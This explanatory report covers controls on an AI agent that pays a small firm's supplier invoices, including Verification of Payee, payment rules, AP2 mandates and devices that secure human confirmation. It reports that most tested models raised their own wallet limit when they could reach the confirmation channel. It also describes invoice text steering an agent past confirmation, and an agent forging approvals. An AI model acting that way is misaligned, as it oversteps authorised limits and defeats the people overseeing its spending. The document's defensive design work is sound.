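Directories are useful for agents because agents often deal with unfamiliar services. Zhang and colleagues describe registries of services, directories that include verified identities, and rankings based on earlier payments. In some systems, the service replies to the agent's request with a price and a payment address. These methods help an agent find a recipient, but the payment service should still ask for confirmation and use the result to inform that request.

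The travel industry asked whether a clearing house could maintain lists on customers' behalf, because consumers cannot be expected to know every brand and location in a hotel group. The European Banking Authority's *Q&A 2019_4800* rejected changes made through an intermediary but allowed banks to outsource managing the lists. The same arrangement would let the firm's payment service use an outside directory while remaining responsible for the entries.

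Hua and colleagues offer a way to detect unauthorized changes. In their insurance scheme, the agent's provider registers a rule together with its settings, such as the list of approved merchants, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Changing the list later would produce a different fingerprint. But adding a merchant legitimately also requires a new registration, which would be inconvenient for a firm that takes on two suppliers a month.

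The firm should also keep a single list. In a question to the European Banking Authority, a bank described accounts on which several people can pay and each manages a separate list under their own login. If all four people at the firm kept separate lists, a supplier that one of them removed could stay on another's list and still count as familiar.

### How a name check works

An exact match with the list shows that the firm has accepted an account before. If the firm has never paid an account, the payment service needs the recipient's bank to confirm who owns it.

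Verification of Payee compares the recipient's name with the account before the payer sends the money. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this free check since 9 October 2025, and banks in other EU countries have until July 2027. It covers transfers in euros, whether instant or not. The UK has a similar check called Confirmation of Payee.

In the European version, the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which compares them with its records. The answer has to come back before the payer can authorize the transfer. There are four possible results:

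- **Match.** The name belongs to the account.
- **Close match.** The names differ slightly, and the payer sees the name the bank has on record. Convera's *How do "close match" results work in Verification of Payee (VoP)?* gives the example of a payer who enters "Joshee Alvarez" when the account belongs to "Jose Alvarez".
- **No match.** The payer gets a warning that the money may go to someone else.
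- **Verification not possible.** The check produced no answer, and the payer gets a similar warning.

The recipient's bank sets the boundaries between results. The Euro Banking Association, a payments industry body separate from the European Banking Authority, reported in *A match made in heaven?* (2025) that the market had no standard for comparing names, so even the difference between "ABC Ltd" and "ABC Limited" could cause trouble. Companies with several trade names are a common source of mismatches because an invoice may carry one name and the bank account another.

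Some banks use a numerical score to compare names. Numeral's *Matching algorithm* describes software that rates the similarity of two names from 0 to 100 and lets the bank choose the score that separates a close match from no match. Setting that score too high makes it hard for the bank's customers to receive legitimate payments, while setting it too low lets strangers learn account holders' names by entering similar ones. The firm therefore can't assume that "close match" means the same thing at different banks.

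For companies, the regulation allows a more precise comparison that doesn't depend on how a name is spelled. A payer can supply a tax number or another official company identifier instead of a name if the payer's bank offers this option and the recipient's bank has the identifier on file.

### What a match does not prove

A match shows only that the account belongs to someone with that name. A fraudulent company with a bank account in its own name will pass, and so will an honest company that has invoiced the firm for something nobody ordered. If the agent takes both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, the check may confirm only that the forger used a name and number that match.

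The check was also designed for a payer who reads the result, so the firm has to adapt it for an agent in three ways.

Under the regulation, a bank must let the payer authorize a transfer even when the check produces a warning. An agent that receives the warning might continue anyway, so the payment service needs a rule that stops the payment when the check finds a mismatch.

Second, a close match reveals the registered name. An agent might treat the difference as a typing error, resubmit the payment with the registered name and get an exact match. The payment service should keep the first result and show it to the person, whatever the agent submits later.

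Third, businesses may opt out of name checks when they submit several payments as a batch. A firm that pays all its invoices together on Fridays could opt out without thinking about new suppliers. It should stay opted in, or at least send the first payment to each new supplier separately.

Ignoring a warning can also affect who bears the loss. If the payer's bank carries out the check correctly, it is not liable for a transfer that goes to the wrong recipient because of an incorrect account number, but it has to refund the payer if the payment goes wrong because it didn't carry out the check properly. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* states that customers who continue after a mismatch without correcting the details accept full responsibility for the payment.

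### The evidence on fraud and misdirected payments

Name checks are now routine in Europe. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counted 2,768 participating payment providers in April 2026. Latvia's central bank processed 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026 (Latvijas Banka, 2026). These figures measure use, but it is much less clear how much fraud the checks prevent.

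RegTech Analyst's *Why hesitating on Verification of Payee could cost banks* (2026) repeats the claim that name checks reduced fraud of all kinds by 81% and misdirected payments by 67% in countries such as the Netherlands and the UK. The article is based on an interview with a payments executive and gives no study or method for these figures.

British data give reason to doubt the 81% figure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports independent research on scams in which victims make the transfer themselves. Losses fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, after banks had to start reimbursing victims in October 2024. That implies annual losses of about £350 million before the change, when Confirmation of Payee was already in use. If name checks had cut these losses by 81%, the losses without them would have been about £1.8 billion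 a year. That isn't impossible, but a claim of this size needs better evidence.

The 21% fall is not evidence for name checks either, because the research attributes it to reimbursement. The Payment Systems Regulator also warned in *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* that its data from before and after October 2024 are not directly comparable, partly because the definition of a scam changed.

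*Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year*, from Australian Payments Plus, says one financial institution reported more than 570,000 abandoned payments since Australia's Confirmation of Payee began. Some of those payments may have been fraudulent, but some customers may have just corrected a misspelled name and then paid. There is better evidence that people notice the warnings. Industry figures reported by eCommerceNews Australia show that customers spend about three times as long on a mismatch as on a match.

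The same report puts losses from payment redirection scams, in which a payment meant for a real recipient goes to a fraudster's account, at A$167 million in 2025. That was less than 8% of the A$2.2 billion Australians lost to scams of all kinds, but redirection is the type that name checks address most directly. It is probably a much larger share of the risk for a firm that pays invoices.

False alarms could make people less attentive to warnings. In the first month of the European scheme, 80% of 180 million French transactions produced a match or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*. The other 36 million or so did not, yet the bank saw little effect on the number of transfers. Most of those payers evidently went ahead, and most were probably right to. Match rates can improve as banks clean up their records. LUXHUB, which runs a checking platform, reports that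 matches and close matches have exceeded 90% on its system since December 2025.

At the French rate, the firm would get 40 warnings a month if it checked all 200 payments and showed a person every result other than a match or close match. Most would concern the same two or three suppliers, whose names fail the check every time. If it showed only the results for new recipients, of which it has two a month, it would get about five warnings a year. The payment service should therefore store each supplier's first result and, after that, alert the person only if the result gets worse.

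### Changed accounts and shared accounts

Suppose one of the twelve established suppliers emails to say that it has changed banks. The payment service should treat the new account as a new recipient, however long the firm has known the supplier. The firm should be more suspicious of this account than of a stranger's, because it already expects to owe the supplier money and won't question an invoice. Someone should call the supplier on a number the firm had before the email arrived. Once the supplier confirms the change, the firm can add the new account and delete the old one.

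Marketplaces create the opposite problem, because a familiar account can receive payments for an unfamiliar seller. If the firm regularly buys through a marketplace that collects payments for thousands of sellers in one account, an exact match would let the agent pay a seller nobody at the firm has heard of.

European law covers part of this. When a payment provider holds one account for several payees, the payer can supply information that identifies the intended payee, and the provider must confirm whether it holds the account for that payee. The Euro Banking Association explains that without this information, the check may return a mismatch only because the bank compares the seller's name with the main account holder's.

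For marketplaces, the recipient list should combine the account with a seller identifier from the marketplace, not the agent. If the payment service can't get one, the firm can either stop every purchase or set a low monthly cap for all the marketplace's sellers combined.

Card payments need the same treatment when a payment processor appears as the merchant instead of the shop. An entry for the processor alone would make every shop it serves familiar, so the entry should identify the individual shop, though the shop may look new again if it changes processors.

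On a blockchain, a known counterparty counts as a new recipient too when it changes its address, and the firm has no bank to ask for the owner's name. The counterparty can sign a message with the key to the old address, which shows that whoever controls that key endorses the new address. But the counterparty may be changing addresses because the old key was stolen, so the firm still needs to confirm the change through a separate contact. A small test payment helps only if the real counterparty confirms receipt through that contact.

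Some tokens also let their holder approve another address to withdraw up to a set amount, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The approval itself moves no money, but the approved address can take it later. The payment service should treat such an approval like a new list entry and require a separate confirmation for it.

### Waiting periods, starting caps and expiry

A new entry is riskiest at first, before the firm knows whether the goods will arrive. India sets a lower limit for the first day of a new delegation, which protects against a new payer, and the firm can set a similar limit for new recipients.

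If someone wrongly adds a supplier on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the firm's daily limit still allows a loss of €8,000. A starting cap of €500 for the first month would limit the loss to that amount. The cap could rise once the month has passed and the first delivery has arrived.

A waiting period helps only if someone can discover the mistake during it. The firm could delay each new entry for 24 hours and notify all four people, so that a colleague who notices a problem can object. The delay has to come before the payment, because an instant transfer arrives within seconds and the payer may not be able to get it back. The person approves the €480 payment directly, so it doesn't have to wait for the entry to take effect.

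Lowering a cap should take effect at once, but raising it should take effect only after a delay. EU rules let customers set their own maximum for instant transfers and raise or remove it immediately. This is convenient for customers, but it also helps anyone who gains access to their login.

Entries should also expire. If the firm added its two new suppliers each month, its list would grow from 12 entries to 36 after one year and 60 after two, including many it would never use again. The agent could still pay each of those unused accounts without asking for confirmation. Twelve months without a payment is a reasonable limit, because it keeps suppliers that bill once a year as long as their invoices arrive on time. If an expired supplier returns, reconfirming it takes about a minute.

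Some events should suspend an entry sooner: a supplier reports new bank details, the bank rejects a transfer because the account has closed, or a name that used to match no longer does. The name mismatch may only be due to a software change at the recipient's bank, but it still justifies one confirmation request.

### The checks on the €480 payment

The supplier's account number is not on the firm's list, so the payment stops, and no later result can release it without a person's approval.

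Next, the payment service compares the supplier's name and tax number with the existing entries. If they match one of the twelve established suppliers, this is a change of bank details and someone has to call that supplier. If they don't, the supplier is new, and the name check result determines how much work the person has to do.

| Name-check result | What the payment service should do with the €480 |
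|---|---|
| Match | Send an ordinary confirmation request |
| Close match | Send the request with both names, the one the agent supplied and the one the bank holds |
| No match | Hold the payment until someone has called the supplier on a number that does not come from the invoice |
| Verification not possible | Send the request and state that nobody has verified the account holder |

The threshold formula helps explain why a name match shouldn't release the payment without asking a person. The firm assumed that 1 in 100 payments to new recipients is wrong. Suppose that 80% of good payments produce a match or close match, as in the French data, and that half of the wrong ones do too, because some fraudsters use accounts in their own names. A match or close match then lowers the chance that the payment is wrong to about 1 in 160. That is still well above 1 in 640, the point at which asking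 a person about a €480 payment stops being worthwhile. The name check would justify not asking only if fewer than about one in eight wrong payments passed it.

After any other result, the chance of an error rises to about 1 in 40, which justifies a phone call even though it is far from proof of fraud. A fifteen-minute call costs the firm about €7.60, including the cost of occasionally refusing a good payment. If it catches four errors out of five, it prevents an expected loss of about €9.50. After a positive result, the same call would prevent a loss of only about €2.40, so reading the request for a minute is enough. If a technical problem prevented verification, the result is weak evidence about the supplier. The chance of an error stays near 1 in 100, and a €480 payment is too small to justify a call.

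If the person approves, the payment service can then offer to add the supplier to the list, with the €500 starting cap. If the person declines, the supplier's next invoice will also need approval.

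## Writing the rule that stops a payment, and enforcing it outside the agent

The firm's limits and recipient list have no effect until a program compares each payment with them. They are easiest to put in the agent's instructions, as a sentence such as "ask before paying a new supplier". If the agent obeys that sentence 99 times in 100 and the firm has two new suppliers a month, the chance that the agent pays at least one of them without asking over a year is about 21%.

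The real risk could be higher, because the agent is most likely to fail on the payments that matter. A language model reads its instructions together with the invoice, the supplier's website and any other text it is given, and any of that text can change what it does next. An invoice strange enough to mislead the agent about the amount may also lead it to skip asking a person to confirm the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent outside text from steering a model, so it treats every model involved in a payment as a potential attacker.

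For the same reason, AP2 requires all validation to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. This applies even to a party that otherwise uses a language model.

The rule should run at the payment service, which holds the money, because an agent can bypass a check in its own program if it has another way to pay, such as a stored card number. The agent should have no credential that works anywhere else. Telling the agent about the limits still helps, since it can then plan purchases that won't be held up.

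### A complete rule for the firm

Under the firm's rule, the payment service executes a payment, refuses it, or asks a person. The service goes through the steps below in order, and the first condition that applies decides the outcome. Most of the figures are the firm's existing limits. Two are new assumptions: the agent may never pay more than €10,000 in one payment, and the firm keeps €15,000 in its account for wages.

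| Step | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request has no valid amount, currency or destination, or it repeats a request already paid or pending | Refuse |
| 2 | The agent's permission has expired, or someone at the firm has suspended it | Refuse |
| 3 | The amount is above €10,000, or the payment would leave less than €15,000 in the account | Refuse |
| 4 | The destination is not on the recipient list, or its entry has lapsed | Ask |
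| 5 | The amount is above €1,500, or the payment would exceed the recipient's own cap | Ask |
| 6 | The payment would take unreviewed spending above €2,000 today or €20,000 this month, or it would be the agent's 26th payment today | Ask |
| 7 | The purchase is outside the agent's permitted categories | Ask |
| 8 | None of the above | Execute |

The refusals come first because nobody should be able to approve a payment that the firm has ruled out. A €12,000 payment to a new supplier meets the conditions in both step 3 and step 4. If step 4 came first, one hurried tap on a phone could release it.

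"Execute" comes last so that a payment has to pass every check. A rule that began with "execute if the recipient is on the list" would let through a €9,000 payment to a known supplier before the service had checked the amount.

If the payment service can't complete a check, it should act as if the condition applied. When it can't read the day's total, it asks a person to confirm the payment. When it can't read the account balance, it refuses the payment, and the agent can try again later.

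When the outcome is "ask", the service should still go through the remaining steps and collect every reason for asking. Otherwise someone might approve a new supplier without learning that the payment also exceeds the daily limit.

Once the person approves, the service runs the whole rule again, because other payments may have gone out in the meantime. If a refusal condition now applies, the service refuses the payment. If there is a new reason to ask the person, it requests approval again, but reasons the person has already seen no longer stop the payment.

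Here is how the rule handles four payments on the same day:

- **€80 to an established supplier for packaging.** The agent has spent €520 so far today. No condition applies, so the service executes the payment.
- **€480 to the supplier the firm has never paid.** The payment gets through the first three steps and stops at step 4. The later steps add no further reason, so the person has to decide only about the supplier.
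- **€300 to another established supplier for paper.** By late afternoon, unreviewed spending has reached €1,850. This payment would bring it to €2,150, so step 6 applies and the service asks. The supplier and the amount are both ordinary, and the person should look instead at why the agent has spent so much today.
- **€12,000 to an established supplier for an order that cost €120.00.** The agent has lost the decimal point. The service refuses at step 3 without asking anyone, and the agent can submit a new request with the right amount.

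A single refusal may result from a typing error, but if the agent sends ten slightly different versions of a refused payment, the service should suspend the agent's permission and alert the firm.

### Who does what in AP2

The firm's rule runs in one place, while AP2 divides the checks among several parties. Version 0.2 defines five roles:

- The **Shopping Agent** finds products, assembles the purchase and requests the payment. This is the firm's purchasing agent.
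- The **Merchant** sells the goods and is normally the recipient.
- The **Credential Provider** is the source of the card or other means of payment and releases it for an authorized purchase. A digital wallet is a typical example, and this role comes closest to the payment service.
- The **Merchant Payment Processor** processes the payment for the merchant.
- The **Trusted Surface** shows the principal what they are about to authorize and obtains their consent.

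One company can take on several of these roles. In AP2, the Shopping Agent is expected to use a language model, and the merchant, credential provider and processor may use one. The Trusted Surface must not contain a language model or hand any of its work to one. If a model wrote the approval screen's text, the screen would be no more reliable than a question in the agent's chat.

A screen produced without a language model can still be inaccurate, because ordinary software can also leave out the supplier's name. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, therefore treats faithful display as a separate requirement.

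AP2 uses a checkout mandate to authorize what the agent buys and a payment mandate to authorize the payment for it. Before either is final, the merchant signs a record of the finished checkout, including the items and the price. Both mandates then carry a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of that record, so a payment mandate for one purchase cannot be used for another.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions that the principal signs in advance, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. An open mandate also includes the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions, it signs the closed mandates with the matching private key and presents them with the open ones. Each of the parties below then checks its part.

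| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | Whether the purchase is the one the merchant signed, whether the merchant is on the list of allowed merchants, and whether the items and quantities meet the conditions |
| Credential Provider and, where applicable, the card network | Payment mandate | Payee, amount, total budget, number and frequency of payments, means of payment, and date |
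| Merchant Payment Processor | Payment credential | Whether the credential is valid for this checkout |

The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs. For example, a supplier can confirm that it is on the firm's list without seeing the other eleven names.

The merchant profits from the sale, so the firm shouldn't rely on the merchant alone to check whether the sale is allowed. AP2 also lets a principal list allowed payees in the payment mandate, and the credential provider checks that list. The firm should use both checks.

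### When a purchase falls outside the open mandate

Suppose that on 1 October the firm signs an open mandate for its twelve established suppliers, with a maximum of €1,500 per payment and €20,000 in total. The agent then tries to buy from the new supplier:

1. The supplier signs a checkout for €480.
2. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends the payment mandate, with the firm's open mandate, to the credential provider.
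3. The credential provider finds that the supplier is not among the allowed payees. It releases no payment credential and returns a signed receipt with an error.
4. The agent takes the same checkout to the Trusted Surface. The person responsible sees the finished purchase and signs both closed mandates directly.
5. The credential provider verifies the new signature and releases a credential for this checkout. The open mandate plays no part in this, and its conditions stay as they were.

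Whether the fourth step happens depends on which error the credential provider returns. AP2 uses the error *unresolved constraint* when a verifier doesn't recognize a condition or can't confirm that the purchase meets it. Developers may treat this error as a signal to ask the person directly. The error *invalid mandate* means that the mandate doesn't approve the requested action, and it is terminal in AP2.

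A supplier missing from the list could fit either description. For the firm, *unresolved constraint* means "ask" and *invalid mandate* means "refuse", so two providers that both follow AP2 could handle the €480 payment differently. Before relying on a provider, the firm should find out which error it returns for an unlisted payee and whether the agent's software then opens the Trusted Surface.

Other parties can also require the person to step in. A merchant that isn't sure it can supply what the user wants may insist on confirmation, and a card issuer may demand an extra authentication step. The firm still needs its own rule, as it does with a bank's authentication checks.

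### What AP2 leaves to implementers

Some of the firm's limits don't fit AP2's standard conditions. The budget in a payment mandate covers everything spent under that mandate. The firm can turn this into a monthly limit by signing a new mandate each month, but the €2,000 daily limit would require signing one every morning.

AP2 lets developers define new conditions, such as a daily limit. A verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed. This is safe, but a credential provider that doesn't support the new condition will reject all 200 of the month's payments.

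AP2 also doesn't fit the firm's recipient list, which relies on bank account numbers, because it identifies a merchant by an identifier, a name and optionally a website. According to its documentation, the initial version supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are on the roadmap. The firm's payment service therefore has to keep and check its own list for transfers.

Implementers also have to agree on the units. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. AP2 doesn't state a unit for the budget. If one company writes the €20,000 budget as 2,000,000 cents and another reads that number as euros, the limit becomes €2 million. A test payment just above each limit would reveal the mistake before the agent starts work.

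AP2's protection against using one open mandate for several purchases at once is too weak. The agent's side must not sign an overlapping purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one, while credential providers and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping purchases. The strict duty therefore falls on the side that AP2 itself regards as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it, but the firm should still require its credential provider to reserve the budget for each payment.

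The specification also leaves out how an agent chooses between several mandates, how one agent passes authority to another, how the parties resolve a dispute, and how long they keep the evidence.

### Verifiable Intent and the move to the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed a related specification, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Both that specification and AP2 are now part of the work of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines how the parties create and share a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves what the user consented to.

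Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device. It records the limits and scope of the agent's authority in a signed statement, and each party sees only the parts it needs. It can also work with protocols other than AP2.

If the firm later disputed the €480 payment, the card issuer could check this evidence without relying on logs from the agent's provider. The evidence would show what the person signed, but not whether they had understood it.

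Google announced AP2's transfer together with version 0.2, which Aviv and colleagues date to April 2026. According to AP2's documentation, two FIDO working groups are continuing the standardization, one on agent authentication and one on payments. Kaushik argues that a shared standard would keep companies from defining consent in incompatible ways. That is plausible, but he speaks for the organization that would write the standard.

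The firm should expect the details to change. Every AP2 mandate includes its format version, and verifiers must match that version exactly. Aviv and colleagues say an agent should drop a transaction rather than fall back to version 0.1, which lacks some later defenses against reusing a mandate.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate that will limit what it can spend. Suppose someone at the firm tells the agent to buy a label printer for at most €480. The agent misreads the supplier's terms and drafts an open mandate with a maximum of €600 and no list of allowed payees. If the person signs it, the agent could pay up to €600 to anyone, and every signature would be valid.

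Aviv and colleagues identify this gap as AP2's central weakness. The signatures protect a mandate from changes after signing, but they don't cover the product descriptions, messages and tool results that shaped it. A valid signature therefore doesn't prove that the purchase matches what the user wanted.

The analysis lists 48 threats across five ways of deploying AP2 and rates eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. The researchers demonstrated all eight on a test system they had built, because no complete public deployment was available. This shows that the weaknesses exist in a system built to the specification, but not how often they would cause losses in practice. The researchers also rated the threats on the assumption that the deployment has no defenses of its own.

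The countermeasures they propose translate into requirements for the firm:

- **Keep the escalation rule outside the model.** A fixed, versioned policy in ordinary code should decide when to ask. If part of the system does use written instructions, the firm should record every change to them, since a small edit can alter when the agent asks.
- **Treat the supplier's text as data.** An invoice can report a price or a fee, but it can't justify raising a maximum or removing a restriction.
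- **Display the exact limits.** The Trusted Surface should show "maximum €600" instead of a vague range, and it should state plainly when a mandate has no payee restriction.
- **Reject drafts that go beyond the user's instructions.** If the user set €480, the Trusted Surface should refuse to sign a mandate for €600. It should also refuse a mandate without a payee restriction unless the user has explicitly agreed to that.
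- **Take risk information only from authorized sources.** The agent must not supply the risk score that determines whether the payment needs an extra check, or claim that the check has already taken place.

The fourth requirement works only if the Trusted Surface gets the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The user could type €480 directly into the Trusted Surface. Or the payment service could apply the firm's stored limits, which would catch a mandate for €6,000 but not one for €600.

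Aviv and colleagues also built an automated scanner that combines code inspection with simulated attacks. On their own test system, it found 14 of the 18 threats tested. It found all six where the buyer's and seller's agents shared a set of tools, but only three of five where several agents worked together on each side. Scanning can therefore help, but a clean scan would be weak evidence that a deployment is safe, especially if the scanner's developers didn't build the system.

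### Checking the rule with formal proofs

A payment can also go wrong even when every party follows the specification. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin. This program can prove that a property holds for every sequence of events a model allows, or find a sequence that violates it. The analysis assumes that the agent might choose the wrong service, alter details or repeat requests.

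The team examined 86 cases. Of these, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the models, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. The totals cover all four protocols, so they are weak evidence about AP2 alone. The inconsistencies are in formal models, and the paper distinguishes them from flaws in working products. The team checked ten representative findings further, using real implementations, published software kits and data formats, or executable traces.

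Jiang and colleagues' method is useful for the firm's own rule. They applied it to x402, a protocol for paying for online resources. Its rules for the Cardano blockchain let a seller deliver while a payment is still waiting to enter the blockchain, although the payment can still disappear. Jiang and colleagues specified the property that confirmation must come before delivery. Using Tamarin, they found a sequence that violated it. They then changed only the step that allowed early delivery, and the property held.

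They also proved that the corrected model could still deliver after a confirmed payment. Without this check, a system that never delivered anything would have passed.

The firm needs a similar pair of tests. Every payment to an unlisted recipient must have an earlier approval for that payment, and an ordinary €80 order must still go through without one. A small firm won't write a formal proof, but its payment service could. The firm can at least try both cases with small amounts before it gives the agent real work.

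The two studies complement each other. Jiang and colleagues examine whether the payment and delivery match what the user authorized. Aviv and colleagues point out that a formal model can miss problems if it covers the signed documents but not how the agent came to draft them. In the label printer example, a payment service could pass every proof and correctly enforce a €600 limit that nobody wanted.

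### Comparing existing arrangements

A firm choosing a payment service needs to know what the firm can cap, what makes the service ask a person to decide, and who can loosen the limits. AP2, the research gateway ASU and India's UPI Circle differ considerably on these points.

| | What it can cap | What brings a person back | Who can widen the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle, full delegation | Single payments and the monthly total | An inactive delegation | The network operator sets the ceilings |
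| AP2 | Amount, total budget, number and frequency of payments, payees, items and dates | A condition that the verifier can't confirm, or a request from the merchant or card issuer | The principal, by signing a new open mandate |
| ASU | Actions and amounts over ten minutes, and the uses, total and duration of each standing permission | A new kind of request, or a burst of activity | The user, by ticking "allow similar" during an approval |

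UPI Circle is the hardest to misconfigure because its spending limits are fixed, but they are far too low for this firm. AP2 supports the most detailed conditions, so the person who signs them can also make more mistakes. ASU makes it easiest to widen the agent's authority because the option appears while the person is dealing with a single payment.

The firm should also ask where any commercial product enforces its limits. A product could enforce a cap in a library that the developer installs alongside the agent. Anything able to change the agent's software could then remove the cap, whereas a limit enforced on the provider's servers would stay in force. The firm can test this by sending a payment above the limit directly to the provider, bypassing the agent's software.

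### Who may change the limits

Raising the monthly limit from €20,000 to €40,000 would let the agent spend an extra €20,000 a month without review. Requiring a passkey for a €480 payment but only a password for the new limit would make little sense, because only the password would then protect the extra €20,000.

The payment service should therefore confirm a higher limit the way it confirms a payment, over the out-of-band channel and on the trusted display. The display should show the old limit, the new one and the most that the agent could then spend without review. Because the change affects so many payments, the firm could also require a second person to agree, and someone is usually available in a firm of four.

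Several other changes widen the agent's authority just as much, even though they don't look like higher limits:

- extending the agent's permission beyond its expiry date
- adding a category or removing an escalation condition
- reactivating an agent that someone suspended
- changing who receives confirmation requests, or on which phone

All of these need the same confirmation. Reductions should take effect at once, as with recipient caps, and anyone at the firm should be able to make them alone.

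Under AP2, an agent can't edit an open mandate without invalidating the signature, so a higher limit needs a new mandate, which doesn't cancel the old one. If the firm signs a €40,000 mandate while the €20,000 one is still valid, the agent has €60,000 available, because AP2 counts the budget separately for each mandate. The specification recommends that the agent's application let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't cover management through a separate Trusted Surface. It also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The firm should have its credential provider cancel the old mandate before accepting the new one, and keep one overall total at the payment service.

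Approving an exception must leave the limits unchanged too, as in the stricter rule that Blackburn and colleagues propose.

If the payment service did adjust its limits based on approvals, they would only rise. If someone approved a payment 10% above the cap on single payments once a month, and the service made each approved amount the new cap, a €1,500 cap would reach about €4,700 after a year. Each approval might have been sensible, but nobody would have decided to let the agent make payments three times as large without asking.

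The software can prevent this by storing each approval with its payment and giving the code that handles approvals no access to the limits. If the firm keeps approving the same kind of exception, someone can review the limit separately, when no supplier is waiting for an answer.

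## Choosing the device and channel for the confirmation

When the payment service stops the €480 payment, it has to ask someone at the firm whether to approve it. The answer should count as an approval only if the agent could not have produced it. Kodathala and colleagues apply this test by assuming that an attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including its tools, its chat, the computer it runs on and any credentials on that computer. The location of a credential matters more than its type. A passkey fails the test if it is on the agent's computer but can pass if it is on a separate phone.

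Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that nine of ten models raised their own wallet limit at least once when the agent could reach the confirmation channel. The same model could behave differently from one run to the next, so a firm can't assume that its agent will always wait for permission, even after seeing it do so many times.

### Why the agent's computer is not enough

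"I-HITL" stands for *inalienable human-in-the-loop*, meaning that the agent can't take the decision away from the person even if it fully controls the computer the person is using. Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties of such a protocol:

- **Completeness:** the payment service accepts an approval that the person really gave.
- **Approval-binding:** the payment service accepts an approval for a payment only if the person saw a request for that payment and approved it.

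A service that refused everything would have the second property but not the first.

If every message between the person and the payment service passes through a computer the agent controls, no protocol can ensure that the service accepts the payments the person approves and rejects the ones they don't. Suppose the person approves a €480 payment on that computer and the service accepts it. The service has received only a series of messages from the computer. Because the agent controls what the person sees there, it can also work out what they would send in reply. It could produce the same messages without showing the person anything, and the service would have to accept them too, because it can't tell the two cases apart. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, since the agent is at one end of it.

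The proof assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start. They could agree on a PIN at a bank branch, but then the protocol would depend on something outside the agent's control, and the agent would learn the PIN as soon as the person typed it on the agent's computer.

Confirming a payment securely requires a *trusted entity* that follows the protocol, is outside the agent's control and can exchange messages with both the person and the service. It could be a phone, a separate hardware device, isolated hardware inside the computer or a bank branch. A trusted entity is not sufficient, because the agent might still impersonate the person to the device, or the device to the service.

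To state what else the protocol needs, let H be the person, T the trusted device and S the payment service. Each channel between them has one of four labels:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent insert or alter messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | It can insert its own |
| Secure | No | No |

A protocol with both properties exists if and only if

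**(i) T → H is confidential or H → T is authentic, and**

**(ii) S → T is confidential or T → S is authentic.**

A secure channel counts as both confidential and authentic.

The first condition requires a protected link between the device and the person. If the person can send the device a message that nobody can forge, the device can refuse to sign any payment the person hasn't approved. If the device can instead show the person something the agent can't read, it can display a one-time code next to the payment. The person can safely type this code on the agent's computer, because the device accepts it only for that payment.

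The second condition protects the link to the payment service. The device creates a signing key, and the service needs the matching public key to check the device's signatures. An authentic channel delivers that public key directly. A confidential channel lets the service send the device a secret, which the device can use to prove that the public key is its own. Without either channel, the service might register a key that belongs to the agent, which could then sign confirmations itself, however trustworthy the device's screen.

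In this model the agent can always block or delay messages, so the payment service must never treat silence as approval. The theorem guarantees only that the service can tell whose approval it has received, not that the person has read the request.

### Screen, input and key

Whether a real device meets these conditions depends mainly on its screen, its input and its key.

A trusted input, such as a physical button or a fingerprint sensor, is one the agent cannot operate or simulate, just as a trusted screen is one it cannot alter or imitate. A button also needs a trusted screen, because pressing it conveys only "yes", and the person has to know what they are agreeing to. A keypad can work without a trusted screen if the person types the payment details into the device, but typing a 22-character German IBAN for every new supplier would be slow.

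The key should be *attested*, meaning it comes with a certificate showing that genuine hardware generated it. The certificate traces back to the maker of the device or its operating system. Without the certificate, the service can't tell the device's key from one the agent created.

The key should also be *non-extractable*, so that even the device's owner can't copy it. Otherwise, an employee who would rather not deal with confirmation requests could give the key to the agent and later blame the agent for a bad payment. Breckenridge and colleagues call protection *strong* if it holds even against such an employee, and *weak* if it depends on the employee being honest. Under strong protection, the employee could still approve payments without reading them, but couldn't plausibly claim that the agent had approved them.

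### How existing devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues classify ten devices and methods. The table groups three Ledger hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, by how they manage the key.

| Device or method | Trusted screen | Trusted input | Attested key | Non-extractable key | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text or email | No | No | No | No | None |
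| App that generates codes | No | No | No | No | None |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| World app, which proves that a user is human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hardware wallet, using a key the owner can restore from a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Hardware wallet, using a key that never leaves the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
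| Bank-issued device with a screen and keypad, such as the Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

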